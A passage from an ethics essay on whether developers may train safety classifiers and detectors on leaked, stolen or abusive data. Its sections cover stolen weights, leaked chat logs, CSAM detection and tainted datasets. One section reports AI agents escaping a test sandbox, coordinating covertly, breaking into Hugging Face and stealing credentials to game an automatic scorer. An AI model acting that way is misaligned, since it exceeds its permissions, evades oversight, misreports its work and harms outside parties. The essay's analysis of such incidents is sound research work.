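which shows which numbers the thief altered and by how much. It can also run the same prompts through both models and look for differences in their internal states that a probe could learn to detect. No open-weight model, meaning one whose maker lets anyone download the weights, could supply this record of what a real thief did. But the company could remove the refusals from its own copy and probably learn most of the same things.

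The main moral difficulty is what the thief trained the model on. A scammer may well have used real conversations with the people he cheated, and the returned model might be able to reproduce those conversations. Those people have a claim against the company if it puts the model to use without checking what data the thief added. Until it knows, the company should keep the model offline and use it only to investigate the theft.

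### When a rival's model leaks

In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA models on the forum 4chan, about a week after Meta began giving them to approved researchers. In January 2024, a model trained by the French company Mistral appeared on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and datasets. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that a customer's employee had leaked it. He suggested that whoever had posted it might credit Mistral, and didn't demand its removal.

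An owner who reacts that mildly has less reason to complain when hobbyists try the model, but still hasn't given a competitor permission to build a product with it. The stolen model that a stranger offered the classifier developer is a much clearer case, because its owner hasn't tolerated any use of it and may not even know about the theft.

Under US law, a company can be liable for acquiring a trade secret if it knows, or has reason to know, that somebody obtained it improperly. Knowingly buying or receiving a stolen trade secret can also be a crime. A developer who accepts another company's weights from a stranger, with the refusals already removed, would struggle to claim it didn't suspect theft. Once a leak has spread as far as LLaMA's did, the owner may no longer have a secret to protect, although it can still try to enforce its licence.

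A developer would also get surprisingly little for taking the risk. It might want a rival's weights for several reasons:

- To write harmful training examples. A helpful-only version of its own model can do this, as can an open-weight model with the refusals removed.
- To train a probe. A probe's coefficients fit the internal states of one particular model, so a probe trained on the rival's model would be of little use on the developer's own.
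- To find attacks that work on many models. Open-weight models are suitable for this too.
- To find weaknesses in the rival's model itself. Nothing else will do here, but this is the rival's job, and the developer can offer to help.

In July 2026, Hugging Face used a lawful model to do security work that commercial safeguards had blocked, so it didn't need a stolen one. Intruders had broken into its systems, and the company wanted a model to analyse their commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how it first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, and did in hours what would usually have taken days.

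Waiting can have the same effect. In July 2023, four months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released the weights of Llama 2, a better successor, on terms that let most companies use it commercially.

### Models copied from another model's answers

Copying a model by training another one on its answers takes only what the owner agreed to send. In March 2023, Stanford researchers created Alpaca by training a small LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model. They barred commercial use of Alpaca, partly because OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using its models' answers to build competing models.

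Later campaigns were far larger and less open. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges to copy Claude's abilities. The US government has since made similar accusations in a warning about six China-based firms.

The owner's complaint here is mainly about broken promises and, where the accounts were false, fraud. A trade-secret claim is harder to establish because the owner sells these answers to anyone who pays, though a court might still count a network of false accounts as an improper way to get them. An owner that trained its own model on books and articles without asking their authors may have less moral standing to complain, but using false accounts is still dishonest.

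A developer that does the copying itself breaks its own agreement with the model's owner. If it wants to use another company's model to write training examples for a safety classifier, it should ask the owner for permission. The terms usually ban building competing models, and a classifier that blocks hacking requests may not count as one, so the owner could well agree.

The position is less clear for a developer that downloads a model somebody else made by copying another. All three companies that Anthropic accused publish the weights of some of their models, and many safety teams use open-weight models to write synthetic attacks. A team that downloads one of these models has made no promise to Anthropic and has not deceived anyone. It is much like someone who buys from a shop accused of stocking stolen goods, except that the original owner still has everything it had before.

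Telling developers to use open-weight models instead of leaked ones therefore doesn't fully solve the problem, because some open-weight models may themselves have been copied from another company's model. A careful developer can choose a model whose maker documents how it was trained. If none is good enough, using a model that may have been copied still seems much less objectionable than accepting stolen weights, because it doesn't reward a thief or expose anyone's private messages, and the conflict is between two companies' commercial interests.

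When others copy a company's model, the company's logs of the copying are also attack data. Anthropic can fairly easily justify training a detector on those 16 million exchanges, since it was the target. But it reported that one network had mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests to make it harder to spot, so the logs may contain the words of people who didn't know a reseller was passing their questions through a false account.

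### What the extremist forum data can justify

Leaked conversations are harder to justify using than leaked weights because the people who wrote them have a claim of their own. Waldek and colleagues, who got approval to study hacked data from Iron March and Gab, argue that researchers can use such data ethically in certain circumstances. One reason they give is that researchers are losing legitimate ways to get data. X has raised what it charges them for access to posts, and Meta has shut down CrowdTangle, a tool that showed how the public engaged with material on Facebook.

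One view treats privacy as control over where information goes, and doesn't sort data into public and private. On this view, a leak takes control away from the people in the data, and each later user has to show that they aren't taking away more. The harm can be severe. After hackers released the Ashley Madison records, attempts to expose the site's users led to broken relationships, suicides, and imprisonment in countries that ban homosexuality. Waldek and colleagues describe one later study of the data that caused little controversy. They attribute this to the researchers' efforts to remove identities, and perhaps to the researchers' distance from the hack.

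They contrast it with a case from 2016 in which two Danish students collected profiles from the dating site OkCupid and published them, including usernames, ages and sexual preferences. The students argued that the information was already public. OkCupid had the dataset taken down with a copyright claim. But the company had given two other researchers permission to use its data, and their publication also contained details that identified people. Nobody objected for years, until two academics persuaded the researchers to remove those details.

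The earlier OkCupid dataset is relevant because the classifier developer might ask the rival for permission to use the leaked logs. Permission would settle the rival's complaint but do nothing for the users, who had trusted the rival to keep their conversations private. They might reasonably feel that the rival had let them down twice, first when the logs leaked and again when it agreed to their use.

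The extremist study is a poor precedent for training on ordinary people's chats in two other ways. First, it examined a public danger that the forum members helped to create, whereas most people who write to a chatbot are no danger to anyone. Second, it produced findings about how groups behave. Waldek and colleagues note that someone may be happy for a post to be public but much less happy for it to help reveal patterns that others can use to influence them. A classifier goes further because it applies the patterns to individuals and blocks some of those people.

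The study does support a narrower use. Suppose hackers published the internal messages of a service that sells access to stolen e-mail accounts. Criminals would have written most of the messages, which would show how they worked, and nobody could get the same information by asking. A developer could reasonably have one or two people read the messages, note the tactics, write invented examples and delete the file. Victims mentioned in the messages would still have a claim to privacy, so the readers should first remove any names and account details.

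### Writing to the people in a leak

A developer might prefer to ask the people in the leaked logs. Abramova and Böhme (2023) did something similar in *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach*, though for a survey and not to train a model. In 2020 a database leaked with the names, home addresses, phone numbers and e-mail addresses of about 272,000 customers of Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency keys. The researchers downloaded it and wrote to some of the victims to ask what had happened to them since.

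The researchers erased everything in the leaked data except the e-mail addresses, kept those on a flash drive in a safe, and deleted them afterwards. Each person received one message, with no name in it. Their university's ethics board approved the plan, and they told Ledger in advance. Because they couldn't get consent before writing to people, they relied on European rules that allow the use of personal data for research in the public interest. A company training a product would find it harder to rely on those rules.

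The replies give some idea of what a developer could expect:

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| Invitations sent | about 31,632 |
| Returned as undeliverable | 943 |
| People who agreed to take part | 186 |
| Usable responses | 104 |
| Requests to erase an address or stop using it | 17 |
| Messages of explicit support | 4 |

Only about 0.6% of the people they wrote to agreed. At that rate, a developer who wrote to 100,000 users of the rival's chatbot would get permission from fewer than 600. The number would probably be far lower, because the developer would be asking for private conversations rather than half an hour of someone's time. Hardly any of the users who agreed would be attackers, and the developer could get harmless chats from volunteers without using leaked data.

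Few people objected, but the others' silence does not mean they agreed. Some never saw the message because spam filters caught it. Others had good reason to ignore it. The survey found that criminals had been impersonating Ledger to trick its customers, and two respondents had received a parcel containing a tampered device. A third of respondents reported blackmail or threats to disclose their data. Several people telephoned or wrote to the university to check that the researchers were real.

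Abramova and Böhme chose not to work with Ledger because they wanted their findings to be independent of the company. A developer doesn't have that reason to contact strangers itself, and a message from the rival would alarm those people less.

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had been testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could exploit software flaws, and it had switched off some of their safeguards for the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents escaped from their isolated test environment, shared discoveries on an improvised message board, and broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and July 13. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20.

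OpenAI hadn't ordered any of this. It asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), the organisations found that the agents already knew how to produce the test's answers. The agents broke in mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could pass off their answers as honestly found.

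The incident left behind several kinds of material, with different owners:

| Material | Whose it was | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Four private code repositories | Hugging Face | The agents downloaded them |
| Private files from tests of hacking ability | Hugging Face's users | The agents copied them and put some in public datasets, partly in encrypted form |
| Passwords and access keys | Hugging Face and some of its users | The agents shared them with each other; Hugging Face replaced the affected ones of its own |
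| Records of the agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI, though they probably contain stolen material | OpenAI gave about 1,300 transcripts to METR and Redwood |
| A log of more than 17,000 attack events | Hugging Face | Hugging Face analysed it on its own machines |
| The research model's weights | OpenAI | OpenAI stopped running the model and moved its weights to restricted storage |

OpenAI did not say in its technical report whether it had deleted or returned the code and the test files. It did say that the agents had stored stolen files in an outside account, and that it kept copies when it removed those files from public view. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials in the copies, which helped show that the two companies were investigating the same attack. If OpenAI had destroyed everything immediately, Hugging Face might have waited longer to learn who had attacked it.

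Neither company announced in these accounts that it would train a classifier on the records. Hugging Face reported only that it had improved its detection and alerts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company used what it learned to make its monitor better at catching the same kinds of behaviour, which could have meant retraining the monitor or only rewriting its instructions. OpenAI also tested an existing safeguard, a model that reviews an agent's riskier actions, on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. The company plans to train future models on more examples of agents harming outsiders, but does not specify where the examples will come from.

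OpenAI has learned from the break-in and has used the records for testing. It is unclear whether it has also trained on them. Other developers will face the same choice, since Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models hacked real systems during testing.

### Whether developers may learn from their own wrongs

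The philosophers who let a beneficiary keep a gain and pay for it mostly had innocent people in mind, and OpenAI was not quite innocent. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet when it shouldn't have. On June 27 an alert led staff to the same kind of test, and the people on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5 the company found that agents had taken control of an internal system, and two days later it resumed testing. OpenAI accepts that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". That makes it more like a laboratory that lets something dangerous escape than like a burglar, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in the experiment.

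Under an old legal principle, nobody should profit from their own wrong. New York's highest court applied it in Riggs v. Palmer (1889), when it refused to let a young man inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned. If the principle covered everything a wrong makes possible, OpenAI would have to ignore the best available evidence of how groups of agents behave when they escape.

That can't be right, because a company that has harmed others through carelessness has a duty to find out why and to stop it happening again. A railway that refused to study the wreckage of its own crash would be committing a second wrong. Hugging Face has as much interest as anyone in OpenAI learning from what happened.

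The young man in the New York case also wanted the inheritance itself, whereas the agents were trying to get information about a test, and the record of how they did it is a by-product. The private test files are the closest equivalent to the inheritance. If OpenAI trained a model on them, the model would score better on the tests without being more capable, and the company would have gained what its agents broke in to get. OpenAI should keep those files, and any transcript that quotes them, out of all training sets.

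A company that gets rare and valuable data whenever a test escapes has slightly less reason to contain its tests. This incentive probably had no influence on OpenAI in July, since the incident delayed its most important training runs and lost it a good deal of trust. The incentive is more worrying for small escapes that no outsider notices, because they do the developer almost no harm and may teach it a lot.

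The developer can meet most of these concerns if it accepts some conditions. One is that the victim should get the records before anyone uses them to improve a product. Ticong (2026) points out in *Hugging Face CEO Asks OpenAI for Agent Traces, $100M Compute* that a company under attack sees only what happens on its own systems, while the company running the agents has the fuller record. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the agents' traces and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defence. By July 27 OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either. It had given Hugging Face special access to its models for defensive work, and it later let METR and Redwood study the transcripts, which is valuable but doesn't give the victim access to them.

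The developer should then separate what its agents did from what they took. It can train on the sequence of actions and the reasoning behind it, but not on other people's code, passwords or data. Investigators may need an untouched copy for a while, but the developer should keep it away from its training teams and delete it once the victims and the investigators agree they no longer need it.

A careless developer also owes compensation for the whole loss, including staff time, outside experts and rebuilt systems, even if that comes to far more than what it learned was worth. Innocent beneficiaries owe no more than the value of their benefit, but that limit doesn't apply to a developer that was careless.

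Someone outside OpenAI should check that it has kept to these conditions. METR and Redwood examined the period OpenAI asked them to cover, July 7 to July 13, to explain the agents' behaviour. Nobody has announced a similar review of what OpenAI does with the records afterwards. An auditor could check compliance by comparing the training sets with a list of the stolen files.

Hugging Face was the target, so it has a much simpler claim to train defences on its own log. Other developers could also learn from the requests that commercial safeguards wrongly blocked during Hugging Face's investigation, but they would have to ask the company first, and it could fairly charge them.

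## Using images of child sexual abuse to train detectors

Possessing images of child sexual abuse is usually a crime, so a developer who collects them to train a detector risks prosecution, however good the detector is. This leaves little room for the arguments about permission and public benefit that a developer could make for using a leaked database.

One reason for such strict laws is that each viewing can harm the person in the picture again. Paroline v. United States (2014) concerned a man who possessed two images of the childhood abuse of a woman he had never met, known in court as Amy. In her statement, Amy said that the crime against her had never really stopped, because strangers went on looking at the pictures. The US Supreme Court ruled that he owed her part of her losses, because everyone who views such images adds to those losses.

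A police officer who looks at an image to find the child has a far better reason than that man, but the person shown may still mind being seen. Even a well-run detection project should therefore show the images to as few people as possible.

### Matching known images and recognising new ones

Fingerprint matching, or hashing, finds copies of known abuse images. An analyst at a police force or child-protection organisation first confirms that an image shows abuse. Software then reduces the image to a short string of digits, called a hash, and adds it to a list. When a user uploads a picture, the company's software calculates its hash and checks it against the list.

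Some hashes match only an identical file. Perceptual hashes give similar pictures similar strings, so a resized copy can still match. If h(x) is the hash of the uploaded picture and h(k) is the hash of a known image, the software reports a match when

d(h(x), h(k)) ≤ t

where d counts the digits that differ and t is the largest difference the company accepts. Raising t catches more altered copies but also produces more false matches.

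The company needs the list but not the images, because matching doesn't learn from examples. The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026) describes a police database that holds millions of files. Border officers can check a phone or laptop against it in about 15 seconds, and they see an alert but not the picture. The check misses any image that isn't in the database, including newly made ones.

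A classifier can recognise new images because it learns from labelled examples, as the classifiers that block jailbreaks do. The most direct way to train one is on confirmed abuse images and lawful pictures it might mistake for them. Somebody therefore has to keep a large collection of abuse images for as long as they want to retrain the classifier.

The case for classifiers has grown stronger as offenders use AI to make new images, which can't be on any list until an analyst has found them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a UK charity that works to remove abuse images from the internet, found more AI-generated ones in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to its *IWF urges EU action as more AI child sexual abuse images found*.

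Classifiers also sometimes flag innocent photos, which matching rarely does. In 2021 a father in San Francisco photographed his small son's infection for a doctor. Google's software flagged the photo, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google still refused to restore the account.

### Who may hold the images

Police hold large collections of these images, which they seize as evidence. In the UK, the Internet Watch Foundation also handles them, under an agreement between police and prosecutors that recognises its work. In the United States, companies send their reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit whose role is set out in federal law. US reports of suspected online child exploitation rose from about 290,000 in 2011 to over 29 million in 2021, according to the center's figures, cited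 in *The perpetual twilight of records* (Rolan and Lewis, 2024).

Thorn, a US non-profit that makes detection software, says it trained its classifier partly on data from the center's reporting line. Universities usually have less access. Rolan and Lewis work at AiLECS, a laboratory that Monash University runs with the Australian Federal Police, and even there the law bars the police from sharing abuse images with the university's researchers. Researchers without access can sometimes send their software to whoever holds the images. In Brazil, academics have written analysis programs for the Federal Police to run on its own collection, so the police share only the results.

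US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess images of child sexual abuse, with no general exemption for research. A company that learns of apparent abuse images on its service must report them, and since 2024 it must keep the reported material for a year. It must also limit how many employees can see it. The company may keep the material longer to prevent online child exploitation. That purpose might cover work on a detector, but the law doesn't mention training, so a cautious company would probably not rely on this provision.

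### How developers get detectors without the images

Developers can avoid most of these legal problems by getting their detection tools from organisations that specialise in this work. Thorn's tools match files against lists of verified images and use a classifier to flag suspected new ones for review. The Internet Watch Foundation's *Image Intercept* is a matching tool for small businesses. The foundation's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* reports that in November 2026 the UK regulator Ofcom extended its matching requirements to more sites, including pornography services. Demand for matching is therefore likely to grow.

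OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes using such tools. The company filters abuse images out of its training data. It checks for them on its services with Thorn's Safer classifier and with blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation. It also reports users who try to upload them.

OpenAI can keep images flagged as possible abuse even under zero data retention, but only for manual review and reporting. This limit is good because without it, a legal duty to report a crime could gradually become a way to build a training set.

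A developer who buys a classifier still faces the moral question, because someone else may have trained it on victims' images. The developer can at least ask where those images came from, who looked at them, and whether the supplier first tried using lawful images.

### Testing whether a model can make such images

Developers also need to know whether their own image generators can produce abuse images. If they test this by asking for one and the generator produces it, they have made an illegal image, because UK law prohibits AI-generated abuse images as well as photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute says in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that most companies have therefore relied on "indirect and imperfect methods".

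The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* is meant to change this. Since June 29, 2026, the government has had the power to make regulations that give authorised testers a defence to certain offences, including making and possessing indecent photographs of children. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) explains that ministers could attach conditions to an authorisation, withdraw it, charge fees and make breaking the conditions an offence punishable by a fine. Parliament would have to approve the regulations but not each tester.

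The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) named AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. It also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and support the researchers' wellbeing. Nobody can use the defence until the government makes the regulations, which it does not appear to have done by early December 2026.

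Even then, the defence probably won't cover training a detector. The Act defines testing as finding out whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether somebody made or adapted it to do so, which doesn't include keeping real abuse images to train a classifier. The main US federal laws on possession appear to contain no similar defence for testers.

The ban on AI-generated images also rules out synthetic data, the usual substitute for real attack data. A developer who generated abuse images to train a detector would commit the crime the detector is meant to catch, and some of the images might show a real child's face.

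### The abuse images in LAION-5B

AI developers have also acquired abuse images by accident. LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B, a dataset of more than five billion links to pictures on the web. Companies used it to train popular image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to abuse images.

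Thiel's team at the Stanford Internet Observatory identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B by hashing, according to SiliconANGLE's *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset* (2023). The team had checked only part of the dataset, so the true number was probably much higher. The researchers sent the matches to child-protection organisations, which could lawfully confirm them, and did not view the images themselves.

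LAION had distributed links, not pictures, so the people holding the images were those who had downloaded them to train a model. Thiel told 404 Media that anyone with the full set had abuse images unless they had taken extraordinary measures to avoid it. 404 Media also described public chat messages showing that LAION's leaders knew of the risk in 2021.

LAION took its datasets offline. Fortune (2023) reports that the Stanford team also wanted developers to delete any training sets they had built from LAION-5B, or have them cleaned, and wanted websites to stop offering older versions of Stable Diffusion. In August 2024, LAION released a new version of the dataset after removing 2,236 links that matched lists from its partners, including the Internet Watch Foundation. The models were harder to withdraw. A Thorn case study, published by Partnership on AI (2024) that November, reported that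 offenders were still using models based on an early version of Stable Diffusion.

Matching could remove only images somebody had already identified. The AI Security Institute still lists reliably detecting abuse images in training data as an unsolved technical problem.

The dataset also included ordinary pictures of children. Information Age, an Australian technology publication, reports that Human Rights Watch checked 5,850 of the links and found 190 identifiable photos of Australian children. Some captions gave the child's name. Developers had used the photos without consent, and a search for abuse images would not have removed them. Replacing abuse images with lawful pictures can therefore still wrong children if nobody asks permission.

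### Training on lawful pictures instead

Rolan and Lewis describe a way to train a detector using neither abuse images nor pictures taken from the web without permission. One part of the system learns to recognise children from ordinary photographs, and another learns to recognise sexual content from pictures of consenting adults. If a picture triggers both parts, the system flags it as possible abuse.

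Some researchers argue against training detectors on images of child sexual abuse. They say it risks ignoring the wishes of the people in the images and could traumatise the researchers who do the work. The images police have seized also don't represent all victims equally, so a classifier trained on them may work worse for children of some ages or ethnic groups.

The existing collections of ordinary children's photos weren't acceptable to them either. Researchers had built several from photos taken from the web without consent. Another came from Australia's passport database, and applicants had to accept this kind of further use to get a passport.

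In 2022 the laboratory therefore launched My Pictures Matter, which asks adults to contribute photographs of themselves as children. Information Age reported a target of 100,000 pictures. Rolan and Lewis preferred to ask adults because a parent would have to consent for a child.

The project collects only an e-mail address from each contributor and does not allow facial recognition. Monash owns the dataset. Police employees may use it for the laboratory's research but not in police operations. Contributors can withdraw individual photos, and one did so after realising they didn't have permission from someone else in the picture.

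Withdrawal is harder once researchers have a fixed version of the dataset, because they may need to keep it to repeat an experiment. Rolan and Lewis accept this difficulty but want assurances that nobody will use old versions indefinitely.

It isn't clear how well such a detector would work, because their paper is about collecting the pictures and doesn't measure accuracy. Requiring two detectors to agree means missing any abuse image that either one fails to recognise. If each recognised its part of the content in 90% of abuse images, and their errors were independent, they would catch only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. The real figure could be lower, since Thorn warns that filters made for adult content may miss signals specific to abuse images.

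False alarms could also be a problem. Suppose the system checked a million family photos with children in them, and the part that looks for sexual content wrongly flagged 0.5% of them. Reviewers would then have to look at up to 5,000 innocent family photos.

Rolan and Lewis think police will very probably still need real abuse images to test and certify the finished tool, so the substitute would reduce the use of victims' images, perhaps by a great deal, but would not end it. Some image generators can produce abuse images by combining what they learned from adult sexual content and ordinary pictures of children (Thorn, 2024), so a laboratory that holds lawful collections of both should not let anyone use them to train a generator.

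### What survivors want

Survivors have been among the strongest supporters of detection. The Phoenix 11, a group of people whose childhood abuse was recorded and circulated, have campaigned for technology companies to find and remove such images. Kerry Smith, the Internet Watch Foundation's chief executive, welcomed the UK's testing plan because AI tools let criminals victimise survivors again "with just a few clicks".

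A victim may support detection without supporting the use of her images for training. When a company matches a known image, it uses her picture to stop the same picture from circulating, so she benefits directly. A classifier trained on her picture mostly helps other people. It may find a child who is still being abused, which is even more urgent, but she may get nothing from it. Her wish to have the picture removed from the internet is therefore better evidence of consent to matching than to training.

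Survivors also disagree about detection. Alexander Hanff, a survivor and privacy campaigner, opposed European rules that allowed companies to scan private messages for abuse images, arguing that victims need confidential ways to ask for help. He objected to scanning, not to how companies train detectors, but his opposition shows that a company can't assume all survivors want the same thing.

My Pictures Matter offers a little evidence of what some survivors will agree to. Several asked whether they could contribute ordinary photographs taken during the period when someone was abusing them. The project welcomed these pictures and added a note to its website that a safe photograph doesn't imply a safe childhood. These survivors could choose which pictures to give, and their offers don't show whether they would have agreed to the use of images of the abuse itself.

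The authorities could ask some survivors whether images of them may be used to train detectors. In the United States, victims can choose whether to be notified when their images turn up in a federal prosecution, and the authorities could ask those who have chosen to be notified. They should not contact those who have declined, because the question could distress them. Nobody can ask the many children whom the police have never identified.

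The best argument for training on these images without survivors' agreement is that it may help rescue children from continuing abuse, and nobody has yet shown that lawful images can train a detector as well. This supports training by police or a closely supervised organisation, but not by every company that wants its own detector. Survivors who object should be able to have their images left out. Removing one person's images from a collection of millions would probably make very little difference to the detector, so there is hardly any reason to overrule an objection.

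### Applying the same limits to other attack data

An organisation could do for leaked chatbot logs what the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children does for abuse images, though none does so now. It could hold a leaked file securely, test developers' classifiers on it and return only the scores. It could also give developers the messages' fingerprints to help them remove stolen conversations from their training sets. Short messages would need extra protection, because somebody could guess a phrase and check whether its fingerprint matched one of those supplied.

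Such an organisation would make it harder for a developer to claim that it needed a copy of the logs. If the developer only wanted to know whether its classifier worked on real attacks, a score would be enough. If it wanted to train on the logs, it would first have to show that paid testers and volunteers could not supply the data it lacked.

Such strict custody would be excessive for most jailbreaks posted on forums. Amy has good reason to mind when another stranger sees her picture, but nobody is harmed when a developer's employee reads a prompt that tells a chatbot to role-play.

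## Removing the taint from data or from a trained model

Developers sometimes find out where data came from only after they have trained on it. Suppose the developer who bought a rival's leaked logs from a broker with false papers trained its classifier on 50,000 texts, 1,000 of them from the leak. The developer can quickly delete the file, but those texts helped to set the weights of a classifier that is already in use.

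Getting consent from the people in the logs, paying them or acknowledging them changes the developer's relationship with them but not the classifier. Deleting or rewriting data changes the file, and retraining changes the model's weights, but the people in the logs may never hear about it.

### Permission and acknowledgement after the event

Consent given after data has been used can permit further use, and the person who gives it may also forgive the earlier use, but it can't make that use permitted at the time. Doctors testing a treatment for cardiac arrest, for example, can't ask an unconscious patient for consent, so they enrol the patient with an ethics committee's prior approval and ask afterwards. Under EU law on clinical trials, a patient who then refuses can object to the use of data already collected.

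That arrangement is defensible because nobody could have asked sooner and because refusing has an effect. The developer has some excuse for not asking sooner, since it believed the broker's papers. But a refusal would have an effect only if the developer was willing to remove the person's texts and retrain the classifier.

Most people wouldn't reply. Abramova and Böhme got agreement from about 0.6% of the people they wrote to after the Ledger leak, and at that rate the developer would get permission for about six of the 1,000 texts. Those writers could release only their own words. Getting consent afterwards is more practical for a stolen model, because one company owns it and can grant a licence.

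Acknowledging the taint is less demanding for everyone. The Vienna Protocol lets surgeons use Pernkopf's atlas if they make its history known, and a developer could similarly state in its documentation that 2% of the training texts came from a leak. Customers could then decide whether to buy the classifier. But the statement would not help the people in the logs, and naming the leak would alert curious readers to a file they could look for. It would be safer to publish the proportion and the kind of source, and name the leak only to the rival and to regulators.

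### Paying for the pirated books

The largest payment for wrongly acquired training data resulted from Bartz v. Anthropic, a lawsuit by book authors. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books, and had also bought and scanned millions of printed ones. It kept both in a central library and trained models on selections from it. Anthropic argued fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, depending on factors such as its purpose and its effect on the market.

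Judge William Alsup analysed the acquisition of the books separately from the training in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Fair Use* (2025). He held that training was fair use, even assuming the models had memorised much of the books, because no infringing text had reached users. He also ruled that keeping pirated copies in a permanent library was not fair use, whatever the company later did with some of them.

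Alsup also rejected two arguments that companies are likely to make about other tainted data. He held that Anthropic's later purchase of copies of books it had pirated would not absolve it of the theft, though it might reduce the damages. Anthropic also argued that it could have borrowed the books or bought them second-hand without paying the authors, but he replied that it had not done so. He doubted that a company could excuse pirating a book it could have bought by training on it at once and then discarding the copy, but he didn't need to decide that point.

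The parties then settled for $1.5 billion. The *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, July 20, 2026) covers 482,460 works at about $3,000 each, before costs and fees, and requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files. One author had asked for AI models to be deleted, but the court refused because this was beyond the scope of the settlement. Anthropic had said that the two pirated collections were not in the training data of any language model it had released commercially. The authors can still sue over what the models write. According to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026), several people have appealed.

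The settlement got rid of the library and compensated authors for the copying, but those authors were easy to find. The administrators could send notices about 99.5% of the works because publishers and copyright offices record who owns what, and the class excluded books without a timely registration. Nobody records who typed what into a chatbot, so a similar payment for leaked logs would miss many more people.

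US copyright law has not settled whether obtaining works improperly rules out an otherwise lawful use of them. In Kadrey v. Meta, decided the same month, Judge Vince Chhabria also found that training on pirated books was fair use. But the law firm Fenwick notes that the two rulings diverge on whether using pirated sources defeats the fair use defence. Chhabria judged the downloading largely by its purpose. His ruling leaves only the claims that Meta shared books with other downloaders, as Van der Sar reports in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*. Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs must wait to appeal.

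The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents rights holders, argued in an October brief in the litigation against OpenAI that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that US courts had still not settled the matter by November 5.

Alsup's distinction between acquiring data and using it fits books better than private messages. An author wants readers and objects to losing a sale. The people in a chat log didn't want strangers to read it, so training on it repeats the wrong if employees have to read the messages to label them.

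### What a trained model remembers

Deleting the file helps the people in it only if its contents can't be recovered from the classifier. Language models can sometimes reproduce text from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered hundreds of passages word for word from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, including names, phone numbers and e-mail addresses. Some of the passages had appeared in only one training document.

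Training data is harder to extract from a safety classifier than from a model that generates text, because the classifier returns only a score, but some risk remains. Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart showed in 2015 that they could reconstruct recognisable faces from a face-recognition model using its confidence scores. An attacker might also work out whether a particular message was in the training set, if the classifier is unusually confident about messages it was trained on. If the message came from a leaked log about hacking, revealing that it was in the training set could be enough to embarrass somebody.

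How much of its training text a classifier can memorise depends on its design. A linear probe with 8,000 coefficients, at two bytes each, takes up 16,000 bytes. If the 1,000 leaked texts average 500 words, they take up about 3 million bytes, so the probe could hold at most about half of one per cent of them. A classifier that is itself a language model with billions of weights has room for all of them. Sharma and colleagues built theirs from language models, so a developer who copies that design has to test for memorisation.

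### Three scenarios in European law

European regulators make a great deal depend on this question. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considered what happens when a company develops a model with personal data it had no right to use. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes three scenarios:

1. Personal data remains in the model, and the company that trained it also runs it. Regulators decide case by case whether the unlawful training makes running the model unlawful too. If the company relies on its legitimate interests, the unlawful start counts in the balancing against it.
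2. Personal data remains in the model, and a different company runs it. That company should have checked how the model was made, including whether the data came from a breach and whether a regulator or court had already found an infringement.
3. The company makes the model anonymous before anyone runs it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, so the original illegality should not affect its operation.

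The third scenario follows from the scope of the GDPR, which gives people rights over information about them. If a model contains no such information, those rights don't apply to it. A company has to prove that its model contains none by showing that the chance of extracting anyone's data, directly or through queries, is insignificant, allowing for every method that the company or someone else is reasonably likely to use. A model that anyone can download therefore needs more testing than one that only employees can reach. The EDPB adds that passing a test against known attacks is evidence of resistance only to those attacks.

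Anonymity also doesn't protect the company from the consequences of the training itself. A regulator can still fine it or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is impossible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

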